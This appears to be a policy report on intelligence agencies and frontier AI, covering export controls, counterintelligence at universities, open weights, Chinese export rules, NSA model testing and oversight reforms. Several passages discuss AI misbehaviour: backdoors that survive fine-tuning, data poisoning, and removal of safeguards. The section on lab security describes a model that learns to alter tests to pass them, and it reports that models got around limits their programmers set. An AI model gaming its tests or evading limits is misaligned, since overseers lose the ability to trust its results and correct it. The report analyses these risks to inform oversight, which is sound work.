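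On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5 (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). No intelligence agency sent the letters, but the department's legal grounds included the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models.

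The law firm Mayer Brown doubts that the department had the power to do this. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three advisory opinions that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The department backed down, which ended the immediate problem but did not settle whether it could send another such letter.

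### The China Initiative

The United States has already run a broad counterintelligence campaign that reached into universities, the China Initiative. The Justice Department launched it in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage and dropped the name in early 2022. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated, and prosecutors charged two dozen of them.

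Few of the academics were accused of stealing anything. Prosecutors charged the vast majority over errors in government paperwork or alleged false statements, and more of the cases ended in dismissal than in conviction, according to Law360's *'Overheated'*. APA Justice, which campaigned against the initiative, lists 24 cases against academics and government scientists in *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*. Nine of them had ended in acquittal or dismissal when the group compiled the list. ASEE Prism (2022) reported that only two of the convictions of academics involved trade-secret theft and none involved an allegation of espionage.

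One of the accused, Franklin Tao, was a chemistry professor in Kansas who had not disclosed a part-time job at a Chinese university. According to *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022), a judge acquitted him of defrauding two federal funding agencies because prosecutors had not shown a scheme to deprive anyone of anything. In 2024, an appeals court overturned his remaining conviction, for making a false statement.

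The record outside universities was also mixed. By September 2021 prosecutors had won convictions or guilty pleas in four of 16 non-university cases of economic espionage or trade-secret theft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). Some of the others may still have been awaiting trial, so a quarter is not a final conviction rate. Nor does the low rate show that the other defendants were all innocent, because these cases are hard to prove, as prosecutors found again when a judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions. But paperwork charges against professors are poor evidence that universities were losing secrets.

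### Fear, funding and departures

Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to estimate how many scientists of Chinese origin had moved from the United States back to China. By 2018, the yearly number of returning scholars was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level among junior scholars and three to four times among experienced ones. The increase sped up after the initiative began, and by 2021 the numbers outside the life sciences were five to six times the earlier level.

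Most of the growth therefore came before the campaign. China was also offering returning scientists more money and prestige, and the pandemic disrupted careers from 2020. The study has no comparison group of similar scientists unaffected by the campaign, so it cannot show how many of the later departures the campaign caused. The returnees were also a very small share of all Chinese-origin scientists in the country.

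In the second part, 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities completed an online survey between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% were worried about collaborating with China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them, and 84% of that group gave fear of legal liability for a mistake on a form as a reason.

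The researchers warn that the results probably exaggerate the harm. They ran the survey for an advocacy group that scientists had founded after prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in a case that collapsed a year later. People frightened by the campaign may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving may never do so. Still, two earlier surveys had similar results, and the answers about forms match the charges prosecutors were bringing.

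The findings on computer science are the most relevant to AI. Engineering and computer science staff were much more likely than those in other fields to consider avoiding federal grants, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for fear of doing research. This matters for openness because a scientist who leaves federally funded work for a company also loses the protection of NSDD-189.

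*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. Nearly half had seven years' experience or less, which the study treats as a sign that tensions had driven out older colleagues. The data are consistent with departures but do not demonstrate them, because they also show the group growing by about 10% a year. At that rate it would almost double in seven years, so about half its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

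In August 2026 the White House published a strategy that takes up research security again, using different methods. It calls for automated vetting of research proposals, continuous monitoring of federally supported projects and more counterintelligence support for research centres, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). The Pentagon announced the same day that it had asked 30 academic institutions to review their foreign ties. The strategy also aims to attract foreign researchers, but attracting them will be harder if the vetting frightens people as the earlier prosecutions did.

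### The harm the agencies want to prevent

The agencies mainly argue that foreign governments get secrets from people with ordinary jobs as well as from professional spies. A House Homeland Security Committee document (2025) quotes a description of academics, students and engineers as "non-traditional collectors", who may not know whom they are helping. It also repeats a 2022 statement by Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, that over 2,000 FBI investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and that the bureau opened a new case about every 12 hours. These figures cover every industry and count suspected rather than proven thefts, so they are weak evidence of how much universities lose.

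Some thefts are well documented. Dechert's *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021) reports that two hospital researchers were sentenced to 33 and 30 months in prison in trade-secret cases, one of which involved research on children's diseases. Ding copied more than 1,000 files from Google. MI5's 2026 alert about more than 100 academics describes another route, in which a foreign intelligence service pays for useful research instead of stealing it.

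Spying does more damage at a frontier lab than in most university departments. Stealing a professor's unpublished paper may gain a thief a few months, because the professor was going to publish it anyway, but a lab whose weights are stolen never meant to release them. The argument for counterintelligence is therefore strongest for companies, although the best evidence that counterintelligence does harm comes from universities.

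### Advice in Britain and warnings in China

Britain has relied more on advice than on prosecution. MI5's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and GCHQ's cyber centre jointly publish *Trusted Research*, guidance for universities that is meant to keep sensitive work safe without ending international collaboration. The agencies wrote it in consultation with academics. It dates from 2019, according to an NPSA communications pack, though the authority had a different name then.

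An AI researcher who wants to work with a foreign laboratory fills in a checklist to judge the risk. Separate guidance covers conferences and particular countries. The advice is voluntary but rests on binding laws, and the University of Edinburgh tells its staff that these precautions can help them avoid "unwanted outcomes - including prosecution". Researchers with a difficult case can also ask a government advice team, which has run since March 2022 (UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026)).

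Under the compulsory Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign citizens need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can study or do research in certain sensitive subjects, including some AI research. A Chinese or Indian doctoral student may need one, while an American in the same laboratory does not. The University of Manchester's *UK government guidance* lists the scheme alongside export controls and the investment law. Much like the recent American funding laws, the scheme controls who does the research but does not restrict the results.

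Nobody appears to have measured how these British policies affect AI research. The agencies' evidence of harm is also hard to check. NPSA's *Implementation Scenario Videos* are short dramas based on "real events" in British universities. They can show researchers what an approach looks like, but not how common approaches are.

China's Ministry of State Security gives Chinese academics similar warnings about foreigners. In September 2024 it told students with access to sensitive research that foreign spies might pose as scholars or consultants, offer well-paid part-time work, or use romance to recruit them. Chinese academics have more reason to be cautious than British ones, because the Counter-Espionage Law is broad and AI staff reportedly face travel controls. A survey like Xie's would be hard to run in China, since the scientists with the most to fear would have good reason not to answer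 honestly.

### The argument over open weights

Publishing a model's weights shares much more than publishing a paper does, because other developers can adapt the model for new uses, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains.

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can check the model. There is good evidence for this, such as CAISI's tests of Chinese models, which other researchers can largely repeat. Outside checks became more important after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its results, but they can easily miss a backdoor.

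A second argument is that nobody needs to steal a model that is free. This is true of the weights, and publishing them would spare a lab the cost of guarding them, but its unpublished methods and data would still be worth stealing. The argument also does little to persuade an agency that mainly fears a rival state will use the model, because publication gives that state the weights.

Opponents point out that a developer cannot recall published weights. A company that finds a backdoor in a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model for every customer in one day. But if 5,000 organisations have downloaded the weights, the company can only publish a corrected version and ask them to switch. Some will have fine-tuned the old model and passed it on under another name, and backdoors can survive fine-tuning. The law firm Baker McKenzie accepts that open models are generally easier to audit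 but notes that criminals can strip out their safeguards.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Researchers have shown repeatedly that fine-tuning can remove safeguards. No agency has shown that a widely used open model contains a deliberate backdoor, so the fear that one will spread this way rests so far on laboratory experiments. The case for openness is stronger for a model whose abilities criminals can already get elsewhere than for the first model that can do something dangerous.

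### China's draft export controls

Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so Beijing's export policy affects researchers everywhere. In July 2026 officials discussed restricting both open and closed models, and possibly treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence, according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy citing Reuters. The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October was much milder towards open models. It covers 23 AI technologies, and would ban the export of some and require a licence for others.

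A large model's core technology would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions, as Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out:

1. Training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.
2. The model has at least 2 trillion weights.
3. Its abilities rank in the world's top ten.

A model can meet one of these conditions but not another. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per token for each weight in use, and many large models use only some of their weights at a time. A model that has 2.4 trillion weights but uses 60 billion for each token would take about 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. That is a tenth of the first threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size. The third condition is harder to plan for because a model can enter or leave the top ten when a competitor releases something.

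Technology that is already public through open release or academic papers would be exempt. Rong's example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranks in the top ten and whose weights anyone can download. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion weights, would not be exempt. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

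The exemption does not cover a model that a company has finished but not yet published. In its answers to reporters (2026), the commerce ministry promised an automatic licence for such models, with approval more or less as soon as the company applies. If officials keep that promise, the rule will hardly slow open releases. But it will give officials a list of what companies plan to publish and a point at which they could later start refusing licences.

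Companies have had to register certain transfers abroad since the day the draft appeared. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with state television. Two quick registrations by well-known companies suggest that the process can work, but they don't show how officials would treat a model that worried them. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. Unlike American policy since 1985, the draft requires developers to get permission to publish even if nobody has classified their work.

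### Publishing attacks on AI training

Papers on data poisoning are useful to attackers as well as defenders. The 250-document study, for example, showed that poisoning a large model might take far less work than attackers had thought, and few criminals could have afforded to run the experiments themselves.

Developers learned the same thing. When Anthropic announced the study, it argued that publishing it helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to plant the documents before training and the developer can inspect the data afterwards. Developers do have that advantage with a small fine-tuning dataset, but it is much smaller with a web crawl.

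The best evidence that publication helps defenders is that NSA and its partners later recommended defences against the attacks described in Nicholas Carlini and colleagues' 2023 paper on expired web domains. Investigators have not publicly traced a poisoning attack to a research paper, but this is weak reassurance, because few victims would know that someone had poisoned their data, let alone where the attacker had learned the method.

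How much to publish should depend partly on whether a remedy exists. Carlini's team could describe both the problem and a remedy that was easy to apply. The weaknesses that American labs found in cryptography also have a remedy, but organisations need years to apply it, so there is a stronger case for withholding the details for a while. A backdoor that survives every known form of safety training has no remedy. Publishing how to build one would help attackers immediately, but keeping it secret would leave most of the people who might find a remedy unaware of the problem.

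Researchers can try to reduce the risk by choosing harmless demonstrations, such as a model that writes gibberish, warning the affected companies before publishing, and leaving out ready-made tools. Whether these precautions work is mostly guesswork. In ordinary software security, companies can count how many attackers use a flaw before and after somebody publishes it. Nobody can make that comparison for data poisoning until AI developers start reporting the attacks they find.

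## Who oversees the labs when intelligence agencies take part

Agencies that advise or test AI companies can make mistakes or misuse their access, so they need oversight too. Countries differ in what their agencies can do to a company, how much those agencies publish, and who can overrule them.

| Country | Legal basis | Strongest action so far | Published findings | Who reviews the agency | Can a company appeal? |
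|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive order and presidential memorandum of June 2026 | Classified judgement of models, and reported requests to pause research | Guidance, but not the NSA's test results | Congress's intelligence committees, inspectors general, courts | The order provides no appeal, but courts can review some other decisions |
| Britain | Acts of 1989 and 1994, and newer security laws | MI5 alert about a Chinese institute; ministers have blocked a technology licence | Advice and research, but not secret intelligence | Parliamentary committee, Investigatory Powers Commissioner, tribunal | Yes, in court, if ministers block a deal |
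| China | Intelligence, counter-espionage, data and cybersecurity laws | Reported travel limits on AI staff, though the MSS's part is unclear | Warnings, with little evidence | The Communist Party | On paper against penalties, but not against data security reviews |
| South Korea | The intelligence service's cybersecurity role | Advice, after which ministries blocked DeepSeek | A summary | Intelligence committee of the National Assembly | Not against advice |
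| Taiwan | National Intelligence Services Act | Public warning about five apps | Test scores and a summary | Legislature and the Control Yuan, a state watchdog | Not against a warning |
| Czechia | Cyber Security Act | Warning that operators must act on | Detailed reasons, partly from secret sources | Parliamentary commission | No obvious route for a foreign developer |
| Australia | Protective security rules for government | Ban on DeepSeek in government | The conclusion only | Inspector-general and parliamentary committee | No special appeal, but courts could review the ban |

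The agencies with the most formal power are not always the most secretive. The Czech warning about DeepSeek created a legal duty for operators, and the agency explained it at length. The NSA's testing programme is voluntary, but the White House said it would keep the framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

A company's chance of appealing depends largely on whether it has received a formal decision. A court can examine a ban, a fine or a blocked sale more easily than an informal request.

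### The reviewers

In the United States, the House and Senate each have an intelligence committee, and the law requires intelligence agencies to keep both "fully and currently informed". Members can question the NSA's director in secret and influence the agency's budget. But they cannot tell the public most of what they learn, and the public cannot easily check what they do say.

In June 2026, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A journalist at The Economist relayed an unnamed official's reply that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise to find weaknesses in internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports both accounts. They may be compatible,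 since the model could have broken into almost all the systems during an authorised exercise, but nobody has published the results.

The NSA also has an inspector general, who audits the agency and investigates complaints. The inspector general could check whether staff used an unreleased model only as the lab had agreed. However, the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen across the government. Inspectors general also need rules to check against, and the order on model testing provides few.

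American courts act only when someone brings a case. A special court approves some of the NSA's surveillance, but it has no role when a company voluntarily hands over AI models for testing.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and can keep sensitive passages out of their reports. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how agencies use powers such as interception and hacking. Judges must also approve the most intrusive warrants. A separate tribunal hears complaints from people and organisations that think an agency has acted unlawfully towards them. Most of this system oversees surveillance. The AI Security Institute needs no warrant to test a model with the developer's consent. It is part of an ordinary ministry and answers to Parliament as the rest of that ministry does.

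Australia has a similar gap. Its Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can examine the intelligence agencies that advised on DeepSeek, but the Department of Home Affairs, which is not one of them, made the decision.

In China, the Communist Party supervises the Ministry of State Security, and Xi Jinping chairs the Party commission that sets national security policy. Party inspectors can end the careers of senior officials. Ma Jian, a former vice-minister of state security, received a life sentence in 2018 for crimes including bribery. This system can punish corruption and disloyalty but offers little help to a company that thinks a lawful order is unreasonable. The Counter-Espionage Law lets a company contest a penalty, first with the authorities and then in court, but the Party also leads the courts.

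These reviewers check whether the agency obeyed the law, spent its money properly or served its political leaders. None of them has the job of deciding whether a particular AI model is safe, so they could clear the agency and still miss a technical mistake in its test of the model.

### A random-number standard with a hidden key

The NSA's two jobs, protecting systems and breaking into them, have conflicted before. The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and NIST published in a 2006 standard. Encryption depends on secret keys made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

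The generator uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s. It is easy to multiply a point by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. Each time it runs, the generator calculates two products:

1. From sP it takes its next secret number.
2. From sQ it takes the random output, after dropping 16 bits.

An outsider who sees the output cannot normally find the next secret number. But if whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ, that person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, recover sQ and multiply it by e. Since e × sQ is the same as s × eQ, the result is sP, which gives the next secret number and lets that person predict every "random" number after it.

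Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possibility in 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of knowing the hidden number e. In 2013, news organisations reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, pointed to a deliberate NSA backdoor. NIST advised people to stop using the method and withdrew it the following year. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the method the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it had the hidden number, though most cryptographers now assume it did.

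The design that gave one party secret access also made it easy for another to get in by changing a single value, the point Q. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Q several years earlier, presumably with a point whose hidden number the intruder knew.

A backdoored AI model would pose a similar problem for testers, because it could pass every ordinary test as long as the trigger stayed secret. There is no evidence that the NSA has planted a backdoor in an AI model or weakened its advice on training data. The advice is mostly to use well-known methods that outsiders can check, although they cannot check the classified benchmark.

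### Deciding whether to report a flaw

The American government also has a procedure, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it for spying. The government published the rules in 2017. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA. The board weighs how many people use the software, how easily others might find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. The NSA provides the board's secretariat.

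Keeping a software flaw secret can cause harm. According to The Washington Post, the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Hackers then published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, after the NSA reportedly warned the company, but many organisations had not installed it.

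The U.S. government has published little about how the process works in practice. It reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it usually discloses them. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews a similar process at GCHQ, but no equivalent judge reviews the American board's work.

AI could overwhelm a system designed for human researchers. Mythos found 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software in its first two months, according to Anthropic figures in Insurance Journal. At that rate, about 100 a day, it would match the government's disclosures for all of 2023 in less than half a day. If the NSA found even a tenth as many with its own copy, the board would face about ten cases a day. Officials could discuss only a few properly and would need a general rule for the rest.

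Early access also gives the NSA a reason to want a later release. Suppose the agency uses a model to find 50 useful flaws in foreign networks. Once the public can use the same model, defenders will probably find many of them too, so each week of delay keeps the flaws useful longer. An official could sincerely believe that the model needs more safety testing and also benefit from the delay, and the lab could not tell the two motives apart.

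However, the NSA may decide to disclose more flaws, because keeping them secret is arguably riskier than it used to be. If a model can find a flaw today, a Chinese model may find the same one in a few months. The NSA did warn the public about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. But the companies have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate how long the agency knew before it warned the public.

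### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the NSA

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic created another conflict, because the NSA was using the company's models while the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, tried to exclude them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and wanted to keep terms that banned using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts.

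Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeal court's opinion for what happened next. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, officials ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

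Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September a court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Most security advice on AI training is about outsiders tampering with a model, but in this case the government suspected the developer.

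In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

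The NSA meanwhile kept working with the company. Axios reported that the agency was one of about 40 organisations with early access to Mythos in April. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) notes that the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers helped with live operations. In August, according to DiMolfetta's summary, The New York Times reported more cautiously that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

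The NSA's use of Mythos weakens any claim that all use of Anthropic's products was dangerous. It does not prove that the Pentagon's fears were false, because an agency could reasonably experiment with a model from a company it would not trust with a role in a weapons system.

This arrangement also leaves the NSA with roles that are hard to combine. The agency judges whether Anthropic's next model is dangerous, wants to use that model, and may depend on the company's engineers to get the best from it. It could be lenient with a supplier it needs, or judge the model strictly to get better terms. No public evidence shows that it has done either. However, the NSA does not completely control access. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

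The government's interests as a customer may already have affected other users. In the spring the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. If so, extra customers could have slowed the government's use. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes the government as apparently seeking to "monopolise" the model's abilities. That seems too strong, since about 50 organisations already had access and Anthropic expanded the programme to roughly 150 in June. Officials also had security concerns about a model that could attack so much software.

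Anthropic had a written decision to challenge, unlike a lab that agrees to a private request, and two courts examined the Pentagon's reasons within seven months.

### What an intelligence agency adds

The best reason to give the NSA a role is its skill. A test of whether a model can break into a well-defended network is only as good as the people who design it and interpret the results, and the NSA employs people who break into such networks for a living. They may also know which methods foreign services use, so they could test the abilities that would help an attacker most. A civilian tester might spend weeks on an attack that a foreign service abandoned years ago.

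The agency can also move quickly. In April 2026 it already had Mythos while CISA, the civilian cyber agency, did not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That gap was partly the result of political choices, since the administration had spent a year cutting CISA's capacity. Some findings also need secrecy. If a model discovers how to break into a power grid, the testers need secure computers and cleared staff before they can write down the result.

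These advantages are a better reason for the NSA to take part in testing than to lead it. CAISI, the civilian tester in the Commerce Department, already had agreements that allowed testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government could take part. NIST (2026) explained in May that developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A civilian body could therefore run the tests and borrow the NSA's experts for the classified parts. The administration seems to have preferred the opposite arrangement. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described a dispute between the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department over who should evaluate models.

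An agency that specialises in hacking will tend to look for hacking, and the NSA's benchmark does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. According to DiMolfetta, the White House told developers in August that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models. Yet a check before release would be especially useful for those models, because the developer cannot recall them afterwards.

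Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the system with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria and keep records that courts and independent experts can later examine. The comparison has limits, because publishing security details could help attackers in a way that publishing a drug trial does not. But governments can publish a rule while keeping some details secret. De Mooy points out that, under export controls, American officials have long published technical thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping their own assessments classified.

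Agency involvement can also reduce foreign trust. Ropes & Gray warned that developers outside the United States may face objections at home if they submit a model to an American signals intelligence agency. A French company, for example, would be giving the NSA weeks to study a product that French ministries might use. After Dual_EC_DRBG, the company's customers could reasonably ask what the NSA had learned and whether it had reported every flaw. The same problem would arise if a British company gave a model to China's Ministry of State Security.

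### A well-guarded lab can still make an unsafe model

Officials often discuss protecting AI from spies and making it safe as though one led to the other, which is partly true. Good security keeps models away from thieves who would remove their safeguards, and makes it harder for an outsider to tamper with training. Without that protection, a lab cannot be sure what its model has learned.

Security only keeps out people who should not be there. Suppose a lab with perfect guards, honest staff and untouched data rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the code, because that earns the same reward. Every hash and signature in the lab would still be correct. The NSA's benchmark might show that the model was an excellent hacker without showing that it cheated.

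This kind of failure already worries officials. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that the administration changed its policy partly because advanced models had in some cases got around limits set by their programmers. Tighter security at a data centre would not correct the training that produced that behaviour.

Security can also make such faults harder to find. If a lab lets only a few cleared employees study a model, fewer people will notice odd behaviour, and those who do may not be allowed to ask outside researchers about it. A lab therefore has to test separately for theft, tampering and bad behaviour. Even these tests may miss faults that appear only when several models work together, which De Mooy calls a blind spot in reviews of individual models.

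### Proposals for reform

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected in October that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The group proposed that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

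The extra step would take time and money, though the Federation of American Scientists considers the cost manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon. That relationship also weakens the proposal, because assessors who depend on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to contradict the department, which oversees the NSA and has been fighting Anthropic in court. They would be much more independent of the labs than of the government. Letting Congress or the Commerce Department choose some of the assessors could help, but it might slow the process further.

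The group also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive models early. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access in August, when no criteria had been published. Public criteria would let a small hospital group or a university understand why it had been left out. But officials would have to handle more applications, and attackers could learn from detailed criteria what kinds of organisation hold a powerful model.

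De Mooy's own proposals are about fair procedure. Each review would have a fixed time limit, after which the lab could release the model unless officials used a specific legal power to stop it. The lab would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. Officials would publish yearly aggregate figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided.

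Release by default would protect a lab from endless delay, but it would also release a dangerous model if the testers were short of staff. Written reasons could reveal parts of a secret test, so officials would have to remove some details. Even the totals could expose a company. If only three labs took part and the government announced that it had restricted one model, customers might quickly guess whose it was. These drawbacks seem acceptable for most models, since without any record nobody can tell whether the reviews work.

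De Mooy also suggests a public threshold, so that a lab can predict whether officials will review its model. Several laws base their thresholds on computing power, which is easy to measure. But better methods let developers get the same abilities with less computing, and fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill with little extra computing. The threshold would therefore work best for choosing which models to test, with the results determining what happens next.

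Congress could put the system into law. The Congressional Research Service notes that one bill would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. A statute could give labs a right to appeal and courts a clear rule to apply, but labs would lose the right to refuse. The law could also become outdated faster than Congress could amend it. Industry would strongly resist. Trump had rejected an earlier draft of the June order that set a 90-day review period, and his former AI adviser David Sacks welcomed the cut to 30 days because labs could comply without delaying releases (Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*).

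An easier step would be to let CAISI publish its findings again. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials for this while praising the NSA's "world-class" expertise. CAISI could publish a summary quickly and hold back details that would help attackers. Civilian leadership would not guarantee openness, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Commerce Department's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national AI laboratory under the Commerce Department to build civilian expertise. That would reduce the government's dependence on the NSA, but the laboratory would need years of funding and would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

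These proposals do little to resolve the conflict between protecting software and exploiting its flaws. One remedy would be to require officials to report every flaw they find while reviewing an unreleased model straight to the software's developers, unless a board outside the NSA approves an exception. The government could publish the number of exceptions each year. The NSA would lose some opportunities to spy on foreign governments, and the public would find it hard to judge the size of that loss because those operations are secret.
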